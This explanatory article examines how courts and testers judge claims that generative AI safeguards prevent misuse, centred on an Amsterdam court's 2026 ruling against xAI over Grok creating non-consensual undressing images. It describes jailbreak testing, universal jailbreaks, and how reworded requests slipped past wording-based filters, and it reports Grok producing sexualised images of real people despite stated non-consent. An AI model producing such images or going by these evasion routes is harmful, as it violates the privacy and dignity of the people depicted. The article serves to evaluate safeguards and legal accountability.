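# Judging claims that an AI system cannot be misused: courts, regulators and the testing of safeguards

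## What it means to say an AI system cannot be misused

Generative AI systems produce text, images, video or computer code on request. People sometimes request things that the developer does not want the system to make, such as instructions for a weapon or a sexualised picture of someone who did not consent to it. Developers therefore add safeguards, which are measures meant to stop a system from causing harm or helping someone cause it. When a court, regulator or journalist asks whether the safeguards work, developers' answers vary widely in strength. Some say that their terms of use prohibit the output, and others that the output has become rare or hard to obtain. Still others say that the system cannot produce it at all, an absolute claim that is much the hardest to support.

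Limner is an image tool invented for this example. A user uploads a photograph, types an instruction ("put her on a beach at sunset") and gets back an altered picture. Its maker offers it on a website, in a phone app and through a programming interface that lets other companies' software send it requests. The disputed output is a picture of a real, identifiable person undressed without that person's consent.

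### How a request passes through the system

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an AI model from an AI system. The model is the trained network that turns an input into an output, and the system is the finished product around it. In the report's example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. Many safeguards are part of the system, not the model. Each route by which users reach the model is a deployment surface. If Limner's website has a filter that its programming interface lacks, a claim that depends on that filter is true only for customers who use the website.

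A request to Limner must first satisfy the account rules. The company might require a sign-in, reserve photo editing for paying customers and cap the number of pictures per day. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from an association of AI developers, lists identity checks, tiers of access and geographic restrictions among such controls. None of them depends on what the user asks for. They reduce the number of people who can attempt misuse, slow down repeated attempts and, where the company checks identity, link each attempt to a name. A person with several accounts can avoid much of this.

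The next safeguards check content. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, published on 8 September 2026, describes these checks in a real product. (OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page already lists a card for version 2.6.) Before a request reaches the image generator, a language model compares it with OpenAI's policy, and the system refuses requests that break it. A second model, which OpenAI trained to reason about a prompt's intent, then examines all the text and images going into the generator, as well as the finished picture before the user sees it. A violation at any of these points stops the process. For biological misuse, automated systems and human reviewers also look for patterns in past use, and OpenAI suspends some of the accounts involved.

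Classifiers do this checking. They are smaller models that inspect inputs or outputs and block those they rate as harmful. A classifier usually gives each input or output a score, and the developer chooses the threshold above which the system blocks it. Some classifiers analyze the text or image itself, while others, known as probes, analyze the main model's internal calculations, which takes less computing time. The Frontier Model Forum notes that classifiers consisting of a language model with a written instruction are weak against users who split a harmful request into harmless-looking steps or spread it over several accounts.

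Refusal training works inside the model. A newly trained model has not been taught which requests to decline, so developers train it further on examples of refusals and reward the answers that human or automated raters prefer. According to the Frontier Model Forum, this changes the model's surface behaviour but leaves its underlying capabilities in place. Further training on a few dozen harmful examples can sometimes undo it. A refusal is therefore evidence of how the model tends to respond, but very weak evidence of what it can produce. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) makes the same point about robustness and describes separate input and output monitors as standard for the most capable ("frontier") models.

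Developers stack these layers because each of them sometimes fails, a strategy known as defence in depth. If Limner's input check misses one bad request in ten and its output check misses one bad picture in ten, the two together miss one in a hundred, but only if the misses are unrelated, and an attacker searches for a request that defeats both. The November update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which attacks built to break each layer in turn got through several layers.

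Layers of safeguards also become less effective as attackers learn to get around them. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, guidance from the British government's AI testing body, therefore includes "maintenance safeguards", which are meant to keep the safeguards on access and those within the system effective over time.

### Why nobody can inspect a list of permitted outputs

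An engineer can often tell from the code what a conventional program can produce. A ticket machine, for example, prints the tickets that its programmers wrote into it. Generative AI is built with deep learning. As Bengio and colleagues explain, a deep learning model learns tasks from data instead of following hand-written instructions. During training, an algorithm adjusts the "weights", the strengths of the connections between the network's units, whenever the model makes a mistake. No programmer specifies the patterns that the model ends up using.

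Even if Limner's engineers gave a court every weight in the model, the court would find no single number that represents undressing people. The model produces the forbidden picture by combining skills that the company sells: drawing bodies, changing clothes and keeping a face recognisable. Removing nude images from the training data helps, but it may not be enough, since the Frontier Model Forum warns that unwanted abilities can emerge from combinations of harmless training material.

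Testers cannot work through all the inputs either. *AI Security Leaderboard*, a study by Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation FAR.AI, lists 67 building blocks for attacks on chatbots. Counting only valid combinations, with at most one change of encoding or format in each, these produce more than 100 million distinct attacks, before multiplying by the harmful requests that each attack could carry. The researchers tested a sample, as any tester must. An inspector who reads Limner's code can establish that a filter exists and where it sits in the sequence, but finding out what gets past it requires experiments.

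### Attacks and how testers count them

Adversarial prompting means writing inputs to make a system produce what its safeguards are meant to prevent. An input or technique that succeeds is called a jailbreak. In red-teaming, the developer authorises people to attempt jailbreaks in order to find and measure weaknesses.

Jailbreaks differ in how much they unlock. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a post about the safeguards on one of its language models, separates minor jailbreaks, which release only material that was probably harmless, from narrow harmful ones, which release one specific dangerous behaviour. A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of forbidden outputs. Timm and colleagues count a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five fields, including chemical weapons and cyberattacks. For Limner, a sentence that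 a stranger can paste beneath any portrait is universal, and much worse than a narrow trick that works on one photograph under one kind of lighting.

The attack success rate is the share of adversarial attempts that yield the forbidden output, and it depends on what the tester counts as an attempt. OpenAI wrote prompts designed to draw prohibited pictures from the larger of its two Images 2.5 models. The system returned a safe picture for 77.0% of them, blocked 21.9% and let an unsafe picture through for 1.09%. The success rate is therefore 1.09% if every prompt counts as an attempt, and about 4.7% if the prompts that ended in a safe picture are left out. An attacker's chance of success also depends on the number of tries. Bengio and colleagues report that attackers given ten tries still succeed about half the time with prompt injection, which they describe as giving a model inputs designed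 to circumvent its safeguards. If the tries were independent, a success rate of 7% per try would produce that result.

A low attack success rate is easy to reach by refusing nearly everything, so it needs a companion figure: the false refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that the safeguards block. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025), on an earlier image generator, shows what the exchange can look like. OpenAI replayed thousands of red-teaming conversations, first with only the filters on prompts and pictures, then with the chat model's own refusals added. The share of unsafe results fell from 4.5% to 2.9%. Wrongful refusals of permitted requests rose from 5.9% to 14.4%. (The permitted requests in such a set probably lie closer to the line than everyday ones do, so ordinary users may have fared better.)

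Some false refusals are deliberate. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably benign, so that a jailbreak that gets only slightly past the classifier doesn't reach anything dangerous. Anthropic calls this a safety margin. As a result, customers sometimes have legitimate work refused.

### Five claims and the evidence for each

Suppose a researcher at a consumer group obtains one picture from Limner that shows a real woman undressed without her consent. What the picture proves depends on what the company claimed.

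A company that says "our terms forbid it" is making a claim about a document, so a picture made in breach of those terms does not refute it. The company can support the claim with the text of the terms and the date they took effect. To refute it, an opponent would have to show that the prohibition is missing, came after the events or conflicts with another of the company's policies. The claim can be true even if the product has no safeguards. The AI Security Institute therefore asks developers to rewrite such statements as requirements that the product can be tested against. "Users are not allowed to" becomes "safeguards must prevent users from", and the developer adds which attackers it has in mind and what it assumes about them.

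"We have added measures" is a claim about past engineering work. Configuration records, deployment logs and a demonstration that the new filter runs on each surface where Limner is sold support it. Proof that the filter was switched off, or that the company never installed it in the phone app, refutes it. The researcher's picture neither supports nor refutes the claim by itself, because a filter can exist and fail, but it gives her a reason to ask which surface the picture came from. A listener may easily take the statement to mean that the measures work, which evidence that the company added them doesn't show.

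A company that says violations are rare should specify whether it means rare among all the pictures Limner delivers or rare among attempts to get a forbidden picture. For everyday use, the right evidence is a random sample of everything Limner delivered, labelled by people. A count of what the filters caught is not enough, because the failures at issue are the ones the filters missed. For determined users, the evidence is an attack success rate, which cannot substitute for the rate in everyday use. OpenAI warns that its test prompts do not represent how often such requests arise in practice, that its automated labels may contain errors and that the findings apply to a fixed set of prompts. One forbidden picture does not disprove a claim of rarity, but a properly drawn sample with a higher rate than the company stated would. Even a true claim of rarity may give little comfort, because if Limner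 makes ten million pictures a day and one in a million is a violation, it produces ten violations a day.

A claim that misusing a system takes great effort needs a threat model, which states who might attack, with what skill, access and resources, and for what purpose. Timm and colleagues measured this effort in dollars. In July 2026 they tested leading chatbots with 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 written by experts, using requests for help with weapons and cyberattacks. Finding one universal jailbreak by random search cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Neither method found one for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so the researchers could give only a statistical lower bound on the cost for those two. Across the models, the cost varied more than a hundredfold. Skill also mattered. The random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok and 18 for Gemini, while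 the experts' attacks produced 385 and 231.

These are good data for a claim about effort, but the study has a major limitation. It left out methods that adapt an attack to the target's responses, so a patient attacker may do better than its figures suggest. The claim of great effort also depends on how the researcher got her Limner picture. It is seriously weakened if she is an amateur who needed ten minutes. If a skilled team worked for three months, the picture supports the claim, at least until somebody publishes the method and others can copy and paste it.

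The remaining claim, "it is impossible", covers every input, every user and every surface, so the one picture refutes it if it is genuine, however rare or laborious it was to produce. The result should be reproducible, because the company may reply that the picture is a forgery or came from another tool. The researcher should record the date, the product version, the surface, the type of account and the exact input, and someone else should repeat the result from that record. Image generators involve chance, so this may take several runs, and the researcher should report how many. In March 2026 an Amsterdam court answered a claim of this kind from xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, by pointing to one video made on the day of the company's denial. *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that the court also noted xAI's argument that a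 100% guarantee was technically unachievable.

Evidence that misuse is impossible is much harder to describe. If a version of Limner could only paste stickers from a fixed set of 500, somebody could check all 500 and the few ways of placing them. For a tool that generates new pictures, the company would need a proof that covers every possible input. A run of failed attacks is not such a proof, because it puts an upper limit on the failure rate but cannot show that the rate is zero. Anthropic, which has a strong commercial interest in saying otherwise, writes that making any AI model fully robust to jailbreaks is "probably impossible". When it trained a classifier against one specific technique that outsiders had reported, it claimed to block that technique in over 99% of cases. That is a strong result against a known attack, but it shows only that the attack rarely works.

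## How an Amsterdam court tested the claim that Grok could not undress people

On 26 March 2026 a judge in Amsterdam ruled in a case brought by Offlimits, a Dutch foundation that runs a helpline and a reporting centre for online abuse. Offlimits wanted an order to stop the chatbot Grok from undressing real people without their consent and from producing child sexual abuse material (CSAM). The companies behind Grok answered that their safeguards already prevented both, and that they had made producing CSAM impossible. CNA's *Dutch court orders xAI, Grok not to create, distribute non-consensual sex images* (2026) described the ruling as one of the first in which a judge considered xAI's responsibility for such images.

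The authoritative text is the Dutch judgment, Rechtbank Amsterdam's *Vonnis in kort geding van 26 maart 2026* (2026; European Case Law Identifier ECLI:NL:RBAMS:2026:3106). Offlimits put a machine translation online, Amsterdam District Court's *Interim judgment of 26 March 2026* (2026). It is readable, but anyone who quotes it should check the Dutch first. For instance, the heading above the central paragraphs concerns CSAM and undressing images, but the translation renders "undressing images" as "images of minors".

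Offlimits sued three companies. X.AI LLC in California develops and runs Grok. X Internet Unlimited Company (XIUC) in Dublin operates the social network X in the European Economic Area and the United Kingdom, and X Corp in Texas offers it elsewhere. Users could reach Grok's image generator through phone apps, the website grok.com, or X, by addressing the @grok account. An option on any picture on X also let them open it in the Grok app or website to edit it, and a button there posted the result back to X.

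### From the launch to the hearing

Around 29 December 2025, Elon Musk announced that X users could have Grok edit pictures they found on the platform. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit organisation, later analysed a sample of images and estimated that users had posted to X about 3 million sexualised images made by Grok in the eleven days to 8 January, or some 190 a minute. It estimated that 23,338 of these appeared to depict children. Offlimits' *Summons in Summary Proceedings* (2026) overstates the second figure by treating all those images as child sexual abuse material, a legal judgement that CCDH had not made. The estimate helps explain the public outcry, but it is weak evidence about the safeguards that the court had to assess in March, because most of them came after the eleven days.

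The companies added restrictions in stages. According to their lawyers, xAI strengthened its safeguards against sexualised images of children around 4 January, partly with input filters that reject certain types of request. Around 9 January it limited image generation to paying users. On 14 January X announced technical measures to stop the Grok account on X from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothes. The lawyers said stricter safeguards for pictures of real people were in place worldwide by 20 January.

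On 16 January, The Guardian reported that its reporters had used Grok to turn photographs of real, fully clothed women into short videos in which the women stripped to bikinis. They could also post such a video on X, with no sign of moderation. A footnote in the summons makes clear that the reporters used the standalone Grok app, whereas X's announcement of 14 January concerned the Grok account on X. The newspaper presented the result as a failure of X's promised crackdown, but the test showed a gap between the app and the account and did not disprove the announcement. It also took place before the safeguards of 20 January.

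On 4 February Offlimits sent the companies a demand letter and a report on its own tests. Offlimits asked them to stop, to confirm this in writing and to accept a penalty of €100,000 for each day they broke that commitment. They did not comply by the deadline. Offlimits applied for a hearing on 19 February and served the summons five days later. The companies' lawyers first responded to the substance on 6 March. They "categorically" rejected "any suggestion" that Grok permitted non-consensual intimate images of real people or CSAM. Their denial referred to the Grok feature inside X, the chatbot at grok.com and the @grok account.

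The two sides met on 9 March, and Offlimits said that its tests still produced such content. The lawyers wrote back the same day that Offlimits had given no details, and asked for the account, tool, exact prompts, dates and results. After the meeting Offlimits ran new tests with Grok, and it sent examples of the output on 11 March, the day before the hearing.

The Amsterdam District Court's judgment gives two dates for the denial. Paragraph 2.13 quotes it from the letter of 6 March, but paragraph 4.17 dates the same words to 9 March, the day of Offlimits' new tests. Jahangir uses the later date. The extracts from the 9 March letter contain only the request for details, so 6 March is probably the correct date, which would put the tests three days after the denial. The discrepancy barely helps the companies, because their lawyers maintained the denial at the hearing, after Offlimits had sent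 its examples.

### What each side had to show

The case was a *kort geding*, a Dutch procedure for urgent matters in which one judge gives a provisional ruling without taking evidence as fully as in a trial. Offlimits chose it because collective proceedings on the merits are slow. Its earlier case against a pornography website had taken more than two years, even though Offlimits sought only an injunction in that case too.

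In such proceedings the claimant has to show an urgent interest and make its facts plausible (*aannemelijk*), but does not need to prove them as it would at trial. A court also treats a fact as established if the other side does not dispute it, or disputes it too weakly. In paragraph 4.16 Rechtbank Amsterdam applied this to the safeguards and found that the companies had not shown concretely enough that their measures worked, while Offlimits had made it plausible that there was at least justified doubt about this.

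Offlimits therefore did not have to establish how often Grok produced forbidden pictures, or even that the safeguards usually failed. Once it had given good reason to doubt the safeguards, the companies had to respond with specifics. Golunova (2026), in *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes*, also interprets the ruling as finding that the companies failed to demonstrate that the measures were effective. The court did not explain why it divided the burden this way, but there is a good practical reason to do so, since xAI has the filters, the logs and any internal test results, while outsiders have only the product's output.

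This doubt also made the case urgent. If the safeguards might not work, there could be new victims at any time, so the court accepted in paragraph 4.22 that Offlimits had reason not to wait for a full trial.

### The reasoning in paragraphs 4.14 to 4.19

The companies pointed to their terms of use, which forbid such content. They said that they had taken effective measures and had "further restricted" pictures of real people in sexualised clothing. They also said that nobody could now generate images anonymously through the @grok account, because only X Premium subscribers could use it to make images. They went further on CSAM, arguing that the safeguards of 4 January made it impossible for Grok to respond to requests for it.

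The Amsterdam District Court first compared the claim that Grok could not undress people with another argument from the same defence, that a 100% guarantee of compliance was technically impossible. IO+'s *Dutch court bans Grok AI from making non-consensual nudes* (2026) gives the lawyers' reason for the second argument, which was that malicious users keep finding ways around security measures. The court thought the two positions did not fit together. They could be reconciled if the first meant only that Grok refuses every such request the defence knows of, and the missing guarantee covered tricks that nobody has found yet. That would be defensible, but much weaker than what the lawyers claimed.

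The judge then questioned why the January measures, as the companies described them, applied to Grok inside X and the chatbot at grok.com but apparently not to the standalone app. The judge could see no reason for the difference. The court wrote "apparently" (*kennelijk*) because it inferred the gap from the companies' own description, and it made no finding that the app lacked safeguards. Perhaps the app shared the website's filters and the lawyers forgot to mention it. But the Guardian had used that app in January, and the companies had had almost two months to clarify whether the measures covered it.

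Offlimits' main evidence was a set of screenshots from 9 March showing that Grok had turned a photograph of a real person into a video placing them in a sexualised context. (IO+ reports a live demonstration in court, but the judgment refers only to screenshots.) The companies did not dispute that Grok had made the video without checking for consent and had processed the person's data in doing so. The court provisionally concluded that the video infringed the person's privacy and their rights under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law. It therefore found it plausible that Grok still facilitated the creation of images that undress people.

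The court did not mention whether the person in the photograph had consented to the test. In Offlimits' earlier tests, the real people had consented to the use of their pictures. If this person had too, it is harder to call the video itself an infringement, but the test is only slightly weaker as evidence. Grok did not ask whether the person had consented, so it would presumably have treated a stranger's photograph the same way.

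The court concluded only that this one video raised reasonable doubt about the certainty with which the companies had declared their measures sufficient. It did not estimate a failure rate, and one video could not have supported an estimate. But the video was enough to count against the companies, because they had rejected "any suggestion" that Grok permitted such images.

The evidence on CSAM was weaker, and the court did not find that Grok had produced any. Offlimits submitted images, also made on 9 March 2026, of a girl whom it described as about 14. One was clearly sexualised, without explicit nudity. Because the girl was fictional, nobody could establish her age, and the court left the legal status of the image open. It found only that users could probe the limits of what Grok would make, and that whether an image was CSAM would depend on context. Some doubt about the safeguards therefore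 remained here too.

The companies had repeated Offlimits' prompts in Grok inside X, and Grok had refused. The Amsterdam District Court considered this too little to remove the doubt. The court did not discuss the test's weaknesses, but there were several. The companies had tested Grok only inside X, whereas the court describes Offlimits' video only as made "on Grok", and a refusal on X is no evidence about the phone app. xAI may also have changed its filters between the two tests, in which case the refusal would show a later fix and would not disprove the earlier failure. Repeating the test only once also proves little.

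The companies also told the court that they had never tested prompts that mention a minor's age, because such prompts are illegal. The court found this hard to reconcile with their unqualified claim that nobody could generate CSAM by prompting. Fear of breaking the law is a real obstacle to testing, and the companies may have been right to take it seriously, but without such tests they could only describe the filters they had installed and what they expected the filters to do. Offlimits had alleged in the summons that Grok's refusals depended on the age given in the request, which only tests with different ages could confirm or rule out.

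### Why blaming the user failed

The companies argued that the user generates the image and that Grok is only the instrument. The court answered in paragraph 4.21 that it did not need to decide whether xAI was itself liable for the images alongside the users who made them, because Offlimits had asked for an order about future conduct rather than damages. It was enough that the images were unlawful and that xAI controlled what Grok could do, which made it the obvious party to stop them.

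This reasoning is persuasive on practical grounds, because an order against the company that sets the filters can work, while an order against every user who might misuse Grok would be hopeless. The court's description of xAI as an "internet intermediary" is odd, since an intermediary normally passes on what others have made, and Grok makes the picture itself. The label did not affect the outcome here, but it might in a claim for compensation, because the judge left xAI's own liability undecided.

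Offlimits had also relied on *Russmedia*, a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union from 2 December 2025 about an advertisement on an online marketplace. As Offlimits summarises it, a platform that processes sensitive data, such as sexual images, must itself verify that the person shown has given explicit consent, and is not excused because somebody else determined the content. Offlimits argued that Grok and X had broken this rule, which applied to them because they had designed the tool and decided what it would accept and produce.

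Jahangir writes that the Amsterdam court applied the same logic as *Russmedia*. The result is compatible with that judgment, but the court never mentions it, so the decision is not authority on how *Russmedia* applies to image generators. When deciding whether it had jurisdiction, the court relied on X.AI's and XIUC's own privacy policies to treat them as controllers, the GDPR's term for those who decide why and how to process personal data. It did not impose a general duty to verify consent.

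xAI has since taken a dispute about users to court itself. In July 2026 it sued a South Carolina man whom it accuses of generating CSAM with Grok. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible for what*, describes this as the first such case, and notes that xAI was at the same time facing suits that argue the opposite.

### The orders and the penalty

The court granted two bans against X.AI and tied the two companies behind X to them.

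| Company | What the court prohibited | Territorial limit |
|---|---|---|
| X.AI | Generating or distributing sexual images by undressing people without their express consent | People who live in the Netherlands |
| X.AI | Producing, distributing, offering, displaying or possessing CSAM made with Grok | Acts in the Netherlands |
| X Corp | Offering Grok as part of X while Grok breaks the undressing ban | People who live in the Netherlands |
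| XIUC | Offering Grok as part of X while Grok breaks either ban | The limits of the two bans |

The limits differ because the legal grounds differ. An image that undresses a real person involves that person's data, so the GDPR applies, and the harm occurs where the victim lives even if the user is in another country. A fictional child has no personal data, so for CSAM the court relied on the general Dutch law of unlawful acts, under which facilitating such material breaches an unwritten standard of proper conduct. X Corp offers no services in the Netherlands, and the court held that it had no jurisdiction over the distribution of fictional images elsewhere.

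Offlimits (2026) announced the next day that the undressing ban applies worldwide, because Grok does not check where the people in its pictures live. The orders do not go that far, and xAI could comply by protecting only residents of the Netherlands if it could reliably recognise them. But a filter cannot tell from a photograph where someone lives, so Offlimits is probably right in practice.

Each company must also confirm to Offlimits in writing that it has complied and how. The published orders set no deadline for this, although Jahangir reports the ten working days that Offlimits had requested. Each company that fails to comply must pay Offlimits €100,000 for every day or part of a day, up to €10 million. This cap applies separately to each of the three defendants, so the total could reach €30 million, although Golunova and Offlimits mention only a single €10 million cap. Offlimits had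 asked for uncapped penalties, and the court also narrowed the claim against X Corp, so Offlimits exaggerated slightly when it said that it had won on every claim.

In paragraph 4.25 Rechtbank Amsterdam explained why it attached a penalty at all. The companies had given users wide scope to edit and spread images, had acted only after a public outcry, and had answered Offlimits late and with a categorical denial. They had kept up that denial in court although the facts and their own arguments gave cause for concern. The court then took them at their word. If they really made it impossible to generate and distribute this material, as they claimed, they would pay nothing. (The machine translation has "As" for the Dutch *Als*, which here means "if", so that in English the court seems to accept the claim.)

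A penalty of this kind works like a bet on the company's own statement. If the company believes the daily chance of a violation is zero, it expects the order to cost nothing and has little reason to object. If it privately puts the chance at 1%, the expected cost is €1,000 a day. A company that objects because no safeguard is perfect concedes that its claim of impossibility was too strong. xAI's lawyers did object, saying, according to IO+, that a fine would unfairly punish xAI for what third parties did.

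The penalty is a fairly crude incentive. The amount is the same for one forbidden image in a day as for a hundred thousand, so a company with rare failures can owe as much as one with no safeguards. Someone also has to discover the violation, and people who make such images in private are unlikely to report themselves. After 100 days of violations, a company reaches its €10 million cap and owes nothing more under this order for further breaches. That is a weak deterrent for xAI, which, according to Offlimits, raised $20 billion from investors around the time of the scandal.

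### How well the reasoning holds up

The companies had a fair complaint about disclosure. The five items they asked for on 9 March are what an engineer needs to reproduce a failure, and Offlimits sent its examples only one day before the hearing, which left very little time to trace a fault across several products. The Amsterdam District Court did not rule on this complaint separately. It discussed the contacts between the parties only when rejecting the argument that Offlimits had not tried hard enough to consult, noting that Offlimits had at first received no answer to its February letter and had accepted the invitation to meet.

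The late disclosure made any repair harder. It hindered the companies much less in defending their claim, because they had issued their denial before they saw the new examples, and anyone who makes such a denial should have run their own tests. They had also had Offlimits' earlier report, including the prompts it used, for more than a month. If they needed more time, they could have argued that they did not yet know whether the safeguards had failed, but they argued that the safeguards worked.

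The quality of the evidence is a more serious weakness. The court relied on screenshots from one party, and the judgment mentions no independent expert and no attempt to repeat the result on the interface that Offlimits had used. This evidence would have been weak if the companies had called the video a forgery, but they did not, and in a *kort geding* that settled the point.

It is also hard to see how any developer could fully meet the court's standard. Nobody can remove every justified doubt about a system that generates new pictures, and the ban makes no allowance for rare failures. The argument that no guarantee is possible was technically sound, but the court used it only to expose a contradiction. Offlimits had a possible answer, because its claims concerned a functionality, and a company can withdraw a function it cannot make safe, for instance by refusing to edit photographs of people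 at all. Even that refusal would sometimes fail, and it would deprive many users of harmless edits, a loss the court did not weigh.

A more modest claim might not have prevented the bans, since an undressing image is unlawful however rarely Grok makes one. But it could have helped the companies on the penalty, which the court justified partly by their unwarranted certainty. Test results for each surface would also have helped. The judgment lists safeguards and their dates, but it records no figure from the companies on how often those safeguards failed.

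### Since the judgment

The orders took effect at once, regardless of any appeal. A search in October 2026 found no report of an appeal, a compliance letter or a penalty payment. Any of these may have gone unreported, particularly a letter, because the companies had to send it only to Offlimits and neither side had to publish it.

Jess Asato, a Labour member of parliament, has since made a similar request to the High Court in London. She wants it to stop Grok from making sexualised images of her. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok making*, she is asking for an order that compels xAI to build permanent safeguards into Grok. Permanent safeguards would be hard to build because attackers learn to get around them, and a court that ordered them would have to decide who checks them and how often, work that the Amsterdam judge left to Offlimits.

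## Where stated policy and product behaviour diverge

Bloomberg's *Grok Sexual Images Draw Rebuke, France Flags Content as Illegal* (2026) reports that Grok published pictures of minors in minimal clothing at the turn of 2026, apparently in breach of xAI's own acceptable use policy, which prohibits sexualising children. Companies write such policies to forbid results, but engineers have to enforce them through narrower measures, such as a filter in one app or the training of one version of a model. The product diverges from the policy wherever a forbidden result can reach the user by a route those measures do not cover.

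Much of the public evidence comes from reporters and researchers who test products from outside. Grok is a well-documented case because X announced a specific restriction on 14 January 2026 and reporters were testing it by the next day.

### Filters that catch the wording of a request

The technology news site The Verge used free accounts to test X's ban on editing real people into revealing clothes. The Hans India's *X Curbs Grok's Bikini Edits on Real People* reported that Grok refused requests that named a bikini or told it to remove clothes. But Grok accepted some requests that described a similar look in different words, and the results sometimes closely resembled a bikini edit. TechSpot (2026) adds that the reworded requests worked in the United Kingdom, where X had said it would block such pictures altogether.

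A filter that mainly checks the wording of a request would produce this pattern, although xAI has not explained how its filter works. A check on the finished picture should work better, because the picture looks the same however the user asked for it. Grok sometimes returned a blurred image, so it probably had such a check, but one that let many sexualised pictures through.

The Verge later repeated the test with a male reporter's photographs of himself. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* (2026) reports that Grok generated images of him in bikinis and fetish gear and rarely refused. X had announced a restriction on pictures of "real people", which includes men. Perhaps xAI had tuned its filters to the complaints in the news, which mostly concerned women and children.

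Social Media Today's *X's Grok chatbot is still generating fake nude images* argues that blocking particular commands can never be enough, because users can phrase a request in endless ways. That is a good reason not to rely on forbidden phrases, but it does little to excuse Grok, which accepted undisguised requests that rival products refused.

Nine Reuters reporters uploaded fully clothed photographs of themselves and one another to Grok and asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions, often stating that the person had not consented. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* reports that Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests between 14 and 16 January, including 31 in which the reporters had warned that the person was particularly vulnerable. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama declined identical or nearly identical requests. The reporters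 did not ask for full nudity, so the test provides no evidence about that.

On 27 and 28 January Grok complied with 29 of 43 further requests, or 67%, down from 82% earlier. xAI's lawyers later told the Amsterdam court that stricter safeguards for pictures of real people were in place worldwide by then. Reuters could not determine why the rate had fallen. If each request was independent and nothing had changed, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in ten.

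xAI answered Reuters' questions with the words "Legacy Media Lies", which it also sent to other journalists. Musk had earlier blamed "user requests" and occasional "adversarial hacking" of Grok's prompts. The second explanation does not fit the Reuters test, in which the reporters stated openly what they wanted and why it was wrong.

### Measures that cover only some surfaces

The subscription requirement that X introduced around 9 January was narrower than it sounded. According to TechSpot, it stopped free users from requesting images in public replies to Grok, but they could still edit pictures on X's desktop site and in its phone app. The standalone Grok app had not changed.

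The announcement of 14 January left a similar gap. Matthews (2026) noted in The Washington Times that X had not mentioned any measures for the standalone Grok website. Paul Bouchaud, a researcher at the non-profit AI Forensics, said that he could still upload a photograph there and have Grok put the person in a bikini, and that he could generate nudity in ways that Grok on X did not allow. The Guardian found the same gap when it tested the standalone app.

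X's statement may nevertheless have been largely true of the account it named. Reuters found that Grok's public account no longer produced sexualised pictures in the same volume. A company has an incentive to fix its public account first, because strangers see the pictures there and complain. That fix does not protect someone whose colleague makes such a picture in a private app.

In June WIRED reviewed hundreds of public links to pictures and videos on Grok's website. Dozens led to sexualised material, some of it made without the subject's consent, and users had recently shared some of the links on X. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that the people depicted included celebrities and US congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. WIRED also gave two prompts from Grok to other chatbots. ChatGPT, Meta AI and Claude rejected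 both, and Gemini accepted one.

xAI and X did not reply to questions about the material, but it soon disappeared from the website, and X removed the links for breaching its rules, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. Social Media Today took WIRED's review as proof that Grok was still generating such pictures. It is certainly proof that the website was still hosting them. To show that the January safeguards had failed, one would also need to know when users made the pictures.

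### Statements that sound stricter than the policy

X had announced two restrictions in January. One banned editing real people into revealing clothes and applied everywhere, to all users of the Grok account. The other banned generating pictures of real people in bikinis or underwear, but only "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal". The British online-safety charity SWGfL noted this limit in the headline of its response, *Grok Restricts Undressing Features But Only Where It Is Deemed Illegal*.

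Neither restriction banned nudity, though the title of The Decoder's *Elon Musk's xAI finally blocks nude image generation following pressure from regulators* implied a ban. Musk had written that, with the adult setting on, Grok was supposed to allow upper-body nudity of imaginary adults. Someone who read the headline and then got such an image from Grok might think a safeguard had failed, when Grok had worked as its maker intended. A tester therefore needs to know the exact rule, including the places and product surfaces it covers, before deciding what counts as a violation.

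The company's wording also became weaker over time. In January X claimed to have measures that prevented certain edits. After an April NBC report that IBTimes UK describes as similar to WIRED's, X's safety team said only that its terms of use prohibit generating "nonconsensual explicit deepfakes" and using its tools to undress real people. "Explicit" is also narrower than "revealing", so a bikini picture might fall outside the first prohibition.

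### What a reporter's test can establish

One genuine picture is enough to show that a safeguard can fail, but failed attempts to obtain one are much weaker evidence that it works. In January an account closely linked to Musk reported trying several prompts without obtaining any nude pictures, and Musk publicly challenged users to break Grok's image moderation. An excellent filter would give the result the account reported, but so would a poor one that happened to recognise those prompts. The same caution applies to the chatbots that rejected WIRED's two prompts.

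A reporter's test also cannot measure how often users receive forbidden material. Reuters' 82% is the rate for requests its reporters wrote to test whether Grok would produce such material. CCDH, the non-profit that estimated the number of sexualised Grok images, similarly tested ten AI platforms by using accounts for 13-year-olds to ask for help with planning violence. Eight of the ten regularly assisted, and 76% of all responses gave harmful help. That rate is alarming as a measure of what a child could get by asking, but the test did not measure how many children ask.

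In January, researchers could sample the pictures Grok posted publicly on X to estimate how often it was misused. The New York Times (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images in nine days and estimated that at least 41% of them, or 1.8 million, most likely contained sexualised imagery of women. CCDH's estimate of about 3 million was higher partly because it also counted men and children and covered eleven days. Nobody outside xAI can draw such a sample from the private app. If misuse moves from public replies to the app, outsiders will see less of it and lose the means to measure it.

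### One model, several products

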